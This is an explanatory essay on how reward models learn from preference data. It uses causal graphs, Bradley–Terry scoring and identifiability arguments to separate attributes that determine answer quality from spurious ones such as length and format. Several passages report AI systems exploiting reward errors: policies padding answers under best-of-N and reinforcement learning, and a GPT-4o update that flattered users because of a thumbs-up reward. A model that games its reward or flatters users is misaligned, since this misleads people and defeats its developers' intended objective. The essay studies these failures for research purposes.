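# Causal graphs of answer generation and labelling: separating what drives preferences from what merely correlates with them

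## Preference data, reward models and causal graphs

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its outputs. It learns from preference data, which are records of a query, two answers, and a label marking the answer that a person (or another model) preferred. People's choices correlate with many features that have little to do with an answer's quality, such as its length or its bullet points, and a reward model can end up scoring answers by those features. Since 2024, several research groups have treated this as a problem of causal inference. They draw a graph of how an answer is generated and how a labeller comes to prefer it, and use the graph to decide what a reward model's score ought to depend on. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates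 the attributes that determine an answer's quality from those that merely correlate with it in the data.

### From comparisons to a score

A labeller usually sees one query with two answers side by side and picks one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several variations. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and train on a binary label. UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, was built from ratings instead, by pairing the highest-rated answer to each query with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, without a labeller.

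"Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that answer to the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, and the pair can still be useful for training. The label also comes without a reason, so if the chosen answer was more accurate, longer and better laid out than the rejected one, that record alone doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write r(Q,A) for the score that the reward model gives to answer A for query Q. Then

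P(A1 preferred to A2) = sigmoid(r(Q,A1) − r(Q,A2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives two answers to a query asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. A1 explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, while A2 trails off into "it's basically just physics". Suppose a reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.8. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers A1 is then sigmoid(2.0 − 0.8), or 0.77. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.26 if the labeller chose A1 and 1.46 if the labeller chose A2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

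Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so 12.0 and 10.8 would have fitted the label equally well, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, under Bradley–Terry, comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant that can differ from query to query.

The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Some developers use a pairwise variant, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner directly. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this variant because it had performed better in earlier comparisons.

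### How a scoring error becomes a target

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection: a language model writes N answers to a query, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it. There the language model in training, called the policy, gets the score as its reward, and the training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

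average r(Q,A) − β × KL(policy, reference).

The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from that of a reference model, normally the policy's starting point, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The optimal policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r(Q,A)/β).

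Optimisation can amplify a small error in a reward model because it favours high scores whether or not they are deserved. Suppose a reward model gives padded answers an undeserved 0.5 points, and one draft in twenty is padded but the drafts are otherwise equally good. Best-of-64 selection returns a padded answer whenever at least one of the 64 drafts is padded, which happens 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of padding by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises the share of padded answers from 5% to 28%, and a smaller β would raise it further. Yet a test of the reward model on ordinary pairs might barely detect the error.

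Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large fixed reward model in place of humans to label the data for smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the large model. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the proxy's score kept climbing while the large model's score rose and then fell. The fall began later with larger proxies. Because the labels came from a model, the exact curves may not carry over to people.

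Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o endorse nearly anything users told it. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, but OpenAI withdrew it within three days. One of the training rewards came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had outweighed the others during reinforcement learning.

Length is the most studied case. Labellers tend to see longer answers as more thorough, and length is about the easiest thing for a policy to change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in five reward models. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.611 for an older model built on DeBERTa and 0.267 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark's ranking at the time.

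Those figures suggest that the bias has shrunk, but a second test complicates that conclusion. For a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues produced a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. The DeBERTa model was at chance on the concise answers and chose the correct one far more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

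Fein and colleagues count the Skywork model among those that overcorrect, even though its scores rise with length across the test set. Both findings can hold because the long answers in a test set differ from the short ones in content as well as length, whereas the padding was meant to change only length. We need a causal graph to state precisely how the two measurements differ.

### Causal graphs

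A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, so changing X could change Y even if all the other variables in the graph were held fixed. The absence of an arrow from X to Y means that X has no direct effect on Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a double-headed arrow stands for a common cause outside the graph.

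A simple causal graph might have three variables: how much care a writer takes over an answer, how long the answer is, and whether a labeller rates it good. Careful writers go into more detail, so an arrow runs from care to length. They also make fewer mistakes, so another arrow runs from care to rating. In this example, length itself has no effect on the rating, so no arrow connects them. The 200 invented answers below fit this graph.

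| Writer | Length | Answers | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Long | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Careful | Short | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Careless | Long | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Careless | Short | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Of the 100 long answers, 78 got a good rating, compared with 42 of the 100 short ones. Length predicts the rating well but does not influence it. The whole gap comes from care, which is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. The gap disappears when careful and careless writers are considered separately. Looking only at cases that share a value of some variable is called conditioning on that variable. Conditioning on care blocks the path from length back to care and forward to rating.

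Conditioning blocks a chain in the same way. If care raised the rating only by making answers longer, care and the rating would be unrelated among answers of equal length. Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows of a path point into, has the opposite effect and opens the path. Suppose half of all answers are accurate and half are long, independently of each other, and an answer wins its comparison if it is accurate, long or both. Among the winners, every short answer is accurate, because a short answer can win only by being accurate, but only half of the long ones are. Someone who studied only the winning answers would conclude that long answers are less likely to be accurate, although length and accuracy are unrelated in the full set.

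The general rule is d-separation, which Liu and colleagues use to decide how a reward model should behave. A set of conditioning variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is outside the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every probability distribution that the graph can represent. A graph is therefore partly testable, because if it implies an independence and the data show a clear dependence, something in the graph is wrong.

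We can use the table to distinguish three questions that everyday language conflates. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) applies them to answer length under the headings of observing, acting and imagining.

Observing asks how often short answers get good ratings, and the table gives 42%.

Acting, or intervention, asks how often answers would get good ratings if someone made them short. An intervention sets a variable by some outside process and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the graph it deletes the arrows pointing into that variable. If an editor cut every answer to the same length, care would no longer have any bearing on length, and half of the short answers would come from careful writers instead of a fifth. The calculation follows what Pearl (2014) calls the adjustment formula:

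P(good | do(short)) = P(good | short, careful) × P(careful) + P(good | short, careless) × P(careless) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%.

The notation do(short) means that the length is imposed rather than just observed. Making every answer long also gives 60%, so length has no effect. The formula requires a record of how careful each writer was, which preference data don't include.

Imagining, or counterfactual reasoning, concerns a single answer that already exists. For example, if a labeller rated a long answer good, we can ask what rating the same answer would have received had it been shorter. Pearl illustrates the method with a student named Joe, whose test score equals 0.7 times his treatment plus 0.4 times his study time plus a remainder specific to him. With treatment 0.5, study time 1.0 and a score of 1.9, Joe's remainder is 1.15. If his study time doubles and the remainder stays the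 same, his score becomes 2.30. For the long answer, we likewise hold fixed everything particular to it, including its writer's care and its labeller's mood, and change only the length. Since length plays no part in the rating, the answer would still have been rated good, with probability 100%.

The three questions have different answers, 42%, 60% and 100%, from the same small graph. Answering them also requires increasingly strong assumptions. The first requires only data, the second also requires a graph, and the third generally requires equations that describe how each individual case would respond. The padding test on mathematics answers is an attempt to answer the third kind of question directly, by producing the other version of the answer. It succeeds to the extent that the rewriting changed nothing else.

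### Training on the average

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a predictor, pools the training data and chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss. Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss is an example. ERM favours any feature that lowers the average loss, regardless of why that feature predicts the label.

A predictor given the length of the 200 answers, but not how carefully they were written, would predict 78% for long answers and 42% for short ones, which are the best predictions length allows for those data. Liu and colleagues give the equivalent example for preference data, where a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words if the longer answer wins 80% of the pairs.

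Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data. If a new generator pads every answer and writes none of them carefully, the length-based predictor still predicts 78% good ratings, but the true figure is 30%. Similarly, the word-counting reward model would be 20% accurate on a data set in which the shorter answer won four times out of five.

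Kim and colleagues came close to that last case with a real reward model of about three billion parameters. They took human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and kept the pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly shorter. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 24.9% of these pairs, about half the 50% expected from guessing. I would not attribute the whole shortfall to length bias, because selecting pairs by which answer won conditions on a collider and probably over-represents careless votes for the worse answer.

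Reward models face distribution shift even when queries and labellers stay the same, because optimisation changes the answers. A policy trained against a reward model moves towards high-scoring answers, which may be rare or absent in the preference data. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the fixed distribution on which developers test a reward model from the one that the trained policy produces. A correction for length that works on the first can fail on the second. Invariant risk minimisation, an older response to distribution shift, looks for a single predictor that is optimal in every training environment, instead of minimising the average loss over pooled data.

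## A causal graph of how answers are written and labelled

A single predictor can be optimal in every environment only if some part of the relation between answers and their quality stays the same across environments. Srivastava and colleagues use a causal graph to specify that part. Crome, their method for training reward models, is loosely based on this graph. They described Crome as "grounded in" an explicit causal model in the 2025 version of their paper, but changed this to "inspired by" in the 2026 version and noted that the model is conceptual.

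### From the query to the score

The graph starts with the query, Q, which shapes the generator's intent, I (what it sets out to say). The generator also has habits, U, such as favoring certain phrasings or writing long answers. Intent and habits together produce the text of the answer, A. Preference data include Q and A but not I or U.

The text has attributes of two kinds. The causal attributes, C(A), determine how good the answer is for the query, and the usual examples are factual accuracy and relevance. The spurious attributes, SP(A), correlate with preferences or with the query in the data but do not determine quality. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the causal attributes are few, and that the spurious ones are so numerous that nobody has a full list. The true reward, R*, depends on the query and the causal attributes. In symbols:

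Q → I → A ← U

A → C(A) and A → SP(A)

Q → R* ← C(A)

The learned reward is the score a trained reward model gives. The model takes Q and the whole text of A as input, so the score can depend on attributes of either kind.

Habits can be a confounder, much as care was in the earlier example of 200 answers. Suppose one of the language models writes longer and more accurate answers than the others. Length then correlates with accuracy in those data. If the developer replaces that model with a terse one that is just as accurate, the correlation disappears, but accurate answers are still as good as they were.

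The paper's main diagram is simpler. It omits I and U and has a direct arrow from Q to C(A), because the query determines which attributes matter. A double-headed arrow between Q and SP(A) represents unstable outside factors that make the two correlate.

The diagram also has a single node for the "human labelled or ground truth reward". A labeller can misjudge an answer, so I will treat the label and the true reward separately and write L for the label. R* influences L, and SP(A) may too.

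### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that the true reward depends only on the query and the causal attributes: R* = f(Q, C(A)). R* is therefore independent of SP(A) given Q and C(A). Length may still predict quality across a whole data set, but if two answers to the same query have the same accuracy, relevance and other causal attributes, the longer one is neither better nor worse.

This assumption is partly true by definition, because the causal attributes are whatever determines the true reward. If politeness turned out to matter for some query, it would be counted as a causal attribute. The assumption can be wrong only once someone writes down an actual list of causal attributes, which may leave out something important. The list also has to be much shorter than the answer, because the independence would hold automatically if C(A) included every word.

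Training aims to make the learned reward meet the same condition. A reward model meets it if, whenever two answers to a query have the same causal attributes, it gives them the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that if someone repeated the whole process of writing and labelling with a different generator or labeller, the relation from Q and C(A) to R* would stay the same, while correlations that involve SP(A) might change. Under this stability assumption, a new generator may write far fewer accurate answers than the old one, but an accurate answer to a given query is still worth as much as before.

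Stability is harder to defend for labels than for quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators who first checked answers for particular errors with others who gave only an overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with those errors. So the instructions alone, apart from any disagreement among labellers, can change how much weight an attribute gets. This violates stability if R* means the label. Stability may still hold if R* means the quality behind the label, but then nobody observes R* directly.

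Neither part of the graph represents the labeller, which matters when the same person writes the query and judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, whose expertise confounds query and label because it leads them to ask about niche topics and to like detailed answers full of jargon.

A correlation can also be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so a model could predict one from the other quite well, even though changing the tide would not change the moonlight. Similarly, spelling mistakes and factual mistakes might go together across most human writers without one causing the other.

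Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a reason to distrust such correlations anyway. Complex causal systems usually consist of smaller independent parts, and a change of domain tends to alter only a few of them. In language, how often features occur together changes more readily than what the words mean. With reward models, optimisation can also break a correlation that holds for every human writer. For example, a policy rewarded for clean spelling can learn to spell perfectly while still getting its facts wrong.

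### The arrows left open

Srivastava and colleagues describe the relation between causal and spurious attributes as bidirectional and potentially complex, without saying which influences which. Influence in either direction is plausible. Making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, and an editor who cuts an answer to 50 words may have to drop a necessary step, leaving the answer incomplete.

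The d-separation rule is for graphs without loops, so this double arrow is best read as shorthand for several possible graphs. The first assumption holds in all of them, because every path from SP(A) to R* runs through C(A) or Q, but the effect of an intervention differs between them. If length influences completeness, shortening an answer can make it worse. Length is still a spurious attribute in that case, because it has no effect on quality except through the causal attributes.

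### Dividing attributes by whether they need the query

Liu and colleagues had earlier drawn a different graph, in which they assume that the query and two answers affect the label only through two summaries. The first, the contextual signal, is how much better one answer meets the needs of the query than the other, and it depends on the query and both answers. The second, the artefact, depends only on the two answers and includes length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". They want a reward model to behave as if the artefact had no arrow into the label.

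This division is practical because it doesn't require a list of good or bad attributes. One can attach a pair of answers to an unrelated query and see which a reward model prefers. According to Liu and colleagues, any remaining preference must come from artefacts.

However, needing the query is not the same as mattering for quality, and the two graphs disagree in half of the cases below.

| | Affects quality | Does not affect quality |
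|---|---|---|
| **Needs the query to detect** | Following the instructions | Agreeing with an opinion the user stated |
| **Visible in the answer alone** | Insulting the reader | Adding an emoji |

An insult makes an answer worse whatever the query, so Srivastava and colleagues class rudeness as a causal attribute. In the other graph, rudeness is part of the artefact, because a reader can recognise it without seeing the query.

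Liu and colleagues concede the point for safety. Their training data could label a safe and an unsafe answer as a tie, and they suggest filtering such pairs with a safety model or written rules. A two-billion-parameter model trained with their method was 70.1% accurate on reasoning questions, compared with 72.3% after ordinary training. They suspect this is because reasoning is partly context-free. I find the explanation plausible, since a derivation that contradicts itself is bad whatever the question, but a two-point drop is weak evidence for it.

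Agreement with the user causes the opposite problem. Suppose a user writes that the moon landing was faked and asks for the evidence. Whether an answer flatters this belief depends on the query, so flattery cannot be part of the artefact. It also doesn't help the answer meet the user's needs, so it doesn't fit the description of the contextual signal. But the label depends only on these two in this graph, so if flattery sways labellers, it has to belong to one of them. It ends up in the contextual signal, which a reward model ought to learn.

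Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also separate features by their relation to the query, but they don't treat either group as bad. Some features describe only the query, such as its topic or the type of task, and others describe the answer, such as its style, length and factual correctness. Features from both groups may affect the reward.

In one of their examples, the best level of conciseness depends on the task. The reward is β(z − γ)², where z is the answer's conciseness and γ is the ideal level, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. (β has to be negative for γ to be the best level rather than the worst.) Conciseness can be measured without seeing the query, but judging whether a more concise answer would be better requires the query. Liu and colleagues' division is based only on whether the measurement requires the query.

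### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use "spurious" both for features that merely correlate with the label and for features that influence the label but should not. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give an example of the first kind. If a data set of film reviews contains mostly positive reviews of famous films, the word "Titanic" will predict a positive label, but replacing it with another title would not change whether readers judge the review to be positive.

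Length may itself influence the labels in preference data. If labellers take longer answers to be more thorough, the graph has an arrow from length to the label L. In principle, an experiment could test whether length affects the label or only correlates with it, by changing only the length of an answer and asking the same labellers again.

Most of the evidence is less direct. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer, often without being better on the criteria that matter for safety. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers of deliberately different quality, and annotators chose the better one in 66.9% of comparisons. Under one assumption about the role of length, about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was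 associated with length. *JudgmentBench* does not call this a bias, since better answers may need to be longer. I think that caution is right and also applies to the clinical result, where the longer answers may have had other merits that labellers noticed.

The two problems need different remedies. If a feature merely correlates with the label, more varied data can break the correlation, and a model that predicted labels perfectly would ignore the feature. If the feature sways labellers, a perfect predictor of their labels would have to use it, so collecting more labels from the same people would not help. A reward model that ignored the feature would be an improvement, but it would score worse on a test set of their labels.

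Calling a feature of this second kind spurious is therefore a judgement about what the label is for. Even with identical labels, a company has good reason to include length if it wants to predict which answer users will click on, but should leave it out if it wants to know which answer is correct.

The same ambiguity affects the graph in which Liu and colleagues' artefact has no arrow into the label. If labellers do favour long answers, that graph describes them incorrectly. It can still describe how a reward model should behave, and Liu and colleagues do call it the desired behaviour. Their method adds artificial pairs to the training data, which changes what the model learns but doesn't affect how people labelled the original pairs.

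Bell and Wang found that this kind of judgement is common. Very few of the 65 papers in the first round of their survey relied on a causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, differed from what a human would use, or were harmful. These criteria can conflict. For example, length is irrelevant to the correctness of most answers, but if labellers rely on it, a reward model that also relies on it is behaving like a human.

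Statistics alone are also not enough to tell which correlations are spurious. In the earlier example of 200 answers, length correlated with the rating without affecting it. Eisenstein uses invented restaurant reviews to show that a word can also affect a review's sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose reviewers use "isn't" in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The word does not predict the sentiment by itself, but changing "is" to "isn't" in "the pizza is delicious" reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the task.

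### When format is part of the request

Srivastava and colleagues get this knowledge from a language model, which they call the oracle. For each query, the oracle names five attributes needed to rate an answer and gives each a weight. One of their examples is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The oracle listed these as the causal attributes:

| Attribute | Weight |
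|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.20 |
| Format | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 |

Format and conciseness together have a quarter of the weight here, even though formatting and length are the paper's standard examples of spurious attributes. I don't think the oracle's weighting is wrong. The user asked for a table, so a paragraph with the same facts would not satisfy the request.

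Joshi and colleagues distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that, when the feature and the label are both present, changing the feature would change the label. The second is the chance that, when both are absent, adding the feature would produce the label. For this query the table is close to necessary, because an otherwise good answer without it fails the request. It is far from sufficient, because a table can contain false claims. A reward model should take such a feature into account but never rely on it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this kind from a language model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

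Another query in the paper asks for plumbing diagrams of a two-storey house, described in natural language. The rejected answer only lists the fixtures on each floor, and Srivastava and colleagues call its list format a spurious attribute. By the reasoning above, though, format matters here too, since the user asked for a description. Similarly, a user who asked for one survey question received a form with 14. The paper counts the form's length among its spurious features, but the answer disobeys the instruction by being too long.

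The general rule that lists or long answers are better is spurious in these cases, but the feature itself can raise the true reward for one query, lower it for another and have no effect on a third. If lists helped on half of all queries and hurt equally on the other half, the pooled labels might show no correlation with format, yet a reward model that ignored format would be wrong on every query. Because the effect depends on the query, C(Q,A) would be more accurate notation than C(A).

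The division also depends on which model makes it. Srivastava and colleagues compared the lists that two oracles, Gemma-3-27B-IT and Gemini-2.0-Flash, produced for 50 queries. On average, the lists shared 3.72 of five attributes as judged by one language model and 3.52 as judged by another. For a query that asked for a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, only Gemma's list included format. Neither list included length, although the query specified it (Gemma's "format" may cover it). An overlap of 70% or more suggests that the lists are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the shared attributes are the right ones, because two language models can easily make the same mistakes.

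### Attributes as functions of the text

Length, format, clarity and every other attribute of an answer are functions of its text, although some also depend on the query or on facts about the world. Changing one attribute therefore requires writing a different answer, which will usually differ in other attributes as well. By contrast, a doctor can change the dose of a drug and leave the rest of the treatment alone.

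This makes an intervention such as do(length = 100 words) ambiguous. An editor could reach 100 words by cutting repetition, examples or warnings, and each choice would affect quality differently. The padding test on mathematics answers in the previous section estimates the effect of one way of adding words, and another way could give a different result. Some combinations of attributes are also rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers often require elaboration, so few are both complete and succinct.

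Srivastava and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They expect some spurious attributes to change whenever a causal attribute does, and designed part of their training method to deal with this. But their global-warming example suggests that the causal attributes also change together, even though the oracle's instructions asked for mutually exclusive ones. A language model rewrote the weaker answer five times, once to improve each attribute. The rewrites for accuracy, completeness and clarity all added a statement that greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere. This is unsurprising, because the oracle had listed explaining the mechanism as a way to improve all three.

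Edits in the other direction have the same problem. To make the better answer less complete, the model deleted both descriptions from the table and left only the names of the two causes. This edit passed a second check that was supposed to reject any edit that changed other attributes, even though the edit shortened the answer and, I suspect, made it less clear.

Liu and colleagues derive two independence claims from the graph with no arrow from artefact to label. One is that the artefact is independent of the label given both answers. Because the artefact depends on the text, it cannot vary once both answers are fixed. The claim is therefore true with or without the arrow, and cannot be used to test whether the arrow exists. Suppose 1,000 labellers compare the same 300-word answer with the same 100-word answer. The difference in length is 200 words every time, so it cannot correlate with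 their choices, even if every labeller chose the longer answer because of its length.

It also conflicts with another of Liu and colleagues' assumptions, faithfulness. Faithfulness is the converse of the d-separation rule and requires every independence in the data to correspond to a separation in the graph. If the artefact has an arrow into the label, the two answers do not separate the artefact from the label, yet the artefact and label are still independent given the answers, so faithfulness fails. In one proof, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the artefact, which would avoid this problem, but a word count has no noise.

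They also claim that the artefact is independent of the label given the contextual signal. This claim is substantive, because many pairs of answers could have the same contextual signal and differ in length. Srivastava and colleagues' claim that R* is independent of SP(A) given Q and C(A) is also substantive, once someone has specified the causal attributes. To test it, a researcher would need answers to the same query that match on every causal attribute but differ in, say, length. The researcher would also need a measure of true reward that did not come from labellers who might prefer longer answers.

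## What preference data alone can identify

Even unlimited preference data from the same generators and labellers, with no sampling error, would leave open some questions about why labellers prefer one answer to another. Data identify a quantity if every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and predicts the same distribution of data gives that quantity the same value. Failing to identify a quantity is sometimes harmless, as with the constant that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave open. Preference data may also fail to identify the effect of length on the label, which matters much more.

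### Two reward models with the same loss

Liu and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. Write s for the contextual signal, a for the artefact (say, the difference in length), and suppose labellers choose according to

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(b·s + c·a + d).

The artefact has no effect if c = 0. Now suppose signal and artefact are perfectly correlated in the data, so that a = k·s + m for some positive k. Then a − k·s − m is zero for every pair, and adding any multiple w of it changes nothing:

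b·s + d = (b − w·k)·s + w·a + (d − w·m).

The left side ignores the artefact and the right side gives it weight w. The two sides give the same probability for each pair, so their loss is the same however many pairs there are. For example, if a = 2s and d = 0 in the training data, the three reward models below agree on a training pair with s = 0.5 and a = 1, but disagree on a new pair with s = 0.5 and a = −1, where the better answer is the shorter one.

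| Weight on signal | Weight on artefact | Training pair | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 38% |
| −1 | 2 | 82% | 8% |

The last model penalises quality but fits the training data as well as the first. Liu and colleagues claim only that the two hypotheses, effect and no effect, are not always distinguishable, and one extreme case is enough to prove that. With a correlation of 0.99, the data would identify the weights in principle, but a developer might need very many pairs to estimate them.

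### One hundred pairs

Suppose in each of 100 pairs one answer is more accurate and one is longer. The cells below give the number of pairs in which the labeller chose the first answer.

| | First answer longer | Second answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer more accurate** | 40 of 50 | no pairs |
| **Second answer more accurate** | no pairs | 10 of 50 |

In every pair, the more accurate answer was also the longer one, and labellers chose it 80% of the time. They may have cared only about accuracy, only about length, or about both. If being more accurate adds x to the difference in score and being longer adds y, the Bradley–Terry formula gives x + y = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and any x and y with that sum fit the data equally well. Ten thousand more pairs of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not help determine x and y separately.

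Now suppose ten of the 100 pairs are mixed, with the more accurate answer being the shorter one.

| | First answer longer | Second answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer more accurate** | 36 of 45 | 4 of 5 |
| **Second answer more accurate** | 1 of 5 | 9 of 45 |

Labellers chose the more accurate answer in eight of the ten mixed pairs, so x − y is also 1.39. Therefore x = 1.39 and y = 0. The overlap condition requires the data to contain such combinations.

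Ten mixed pairs give only a rough estimate of how much length and accuracy each drive the choices. If length alone drove them, the shorter answer would win eight or more of the ten about once in 13,000 tries. If length and accuracy counted equally, this would happen 5.5% of the time, so equal weighting is hard to rule out. With x + y held at 1.39, a 95% confidence interval for y runs from about −1.1 to 0.8. If the shorter answer won 80 of 100 mixed pairs, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.25.

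An assumption can also replace the missing pairs. Assuming that length has no effect gives x = 1.39 from the first table, but this estimate depends on the assumption being true. Mixed pairs reveal only what labellers respond to. If labellers had chosen the longer answer in eight of the ten, the data would have identified a preference for longer answers, but not whether the reward model should score them higher.

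A reward model can also keep relying on a spurious attribute when the data have overlap. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier theoretical result in which this reliance comes from two properties of the training distribution: chosen answers have more of the attribute on average, and the attribute correlates with the features that determine the preference. Collecting more data from the same distribution changes neither property. But correlation alone is not sufficient. In the second table, the longer answer won 74 of the 100 pairs, yet the fitted weight on length is zero. The weight stays nonzero with unlimited data only if there is another problem, such as length predicting the choice even between equally accurate answers, or accuracy being measured imperfectly in the model's inputs.

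A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates imperfect measurement. The preference equals twice the quality of the content plus noise, and length has no effect on it. The reward model observes length exactly but content only through a noisy measure, and a linear regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. Length helps because it carries information about the content that the noisy measure missed. If content and length each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the measurement noise has variance v, the weight on length with unlimited data is

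2ρv / (1 + v − ρ²).

This is zero only if the correlation or the noise is zero. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.5 give 0.53. Real reward models are probably in a similar position, because they have to infer accuracy from text, while length is easy to measure.

### Answers as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when preference data can predict the label for a pair that nobody has judged. They use the potential-outcome framework, which statisticians developed for experiments such as drug trials. There, each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, but the doctor sees only one. In preference data, the treatment is a query with two answers. Each labeller has a potential label L(q, a1, a2) for every possible query and pair of answers, which is the choice they would make if shown them. The data contain these labels only for the few combinations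 the labeller saw.

Under three assumptions, the average potential label equals an average that the data contain:

average of L(q, a1, a2) = average of L among cases with Q = q, A1 = a1, A2 = a2.

Consistency requires a recorded label to be the labeller's potential label for what they were shown. Unconfoundedness requires what labellers see to be independent of their potential labels, so that the people who saw a given pair are representative of everyone. Positivity requires every combination of query and answers to have some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, applying the inverse sigmoid to the average label gives the difference between the two answers' rewards.

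Positivity cannot realistically hold for raw text, because labellers will see almost none of the possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume latent sufficiency, which means that the text affects the reward only through a limited set of latent factors, such as the type of task, truthfulness and style. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of factors, and an unseen pair gets the average label of the judged pairs with the same factors. In the 100-pair example, the factors were accuracy and length, and positivity required the mixed cells.

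The two requirements are hard to meet together, because a longer list of factors makes sufficiency more plausible but leaves more combinations to cover. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 kinds of answer and over a million ordered pairs of kinds, before counting types of query. No data set covers all those combinations, so in practice a model such as Bradley–Terry with additive weights has to extrapolate from the ones observed to the rest.

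The result also assumes the factors are known. A reward model has to learn them from text, and it may learn a spurious feature instead. It may also miss a factor that matters and attribute its effect to a correlated one.

### Truthfulness and following instructions

Overlap can be a practical problem even for two attributes that both matter. UltraFeedback contains scores from 0 to 5 for how truthful each answer is and how well it follows instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set the reward to one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and labelled pairs by this formula. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the correlation between the differences in the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9. The reward models were small neural networks whose input was a fixed numerical representation of each text from the language model Llama-3-8B, without the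 scores.

They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, and on pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, scores in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Poor overlap explains only part of the gap between the columns. The gap is already 4.8 points at zero correlation, probably because conflicting scores partly cancel and make the comparison closer. The 6.7-point fall within the last column is a better measure of the effect of poor overlap. Over the same range, accuracy on the ordinary test fell by only 1.7 points, so a developer who ran only that test would hardly notice the effect. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

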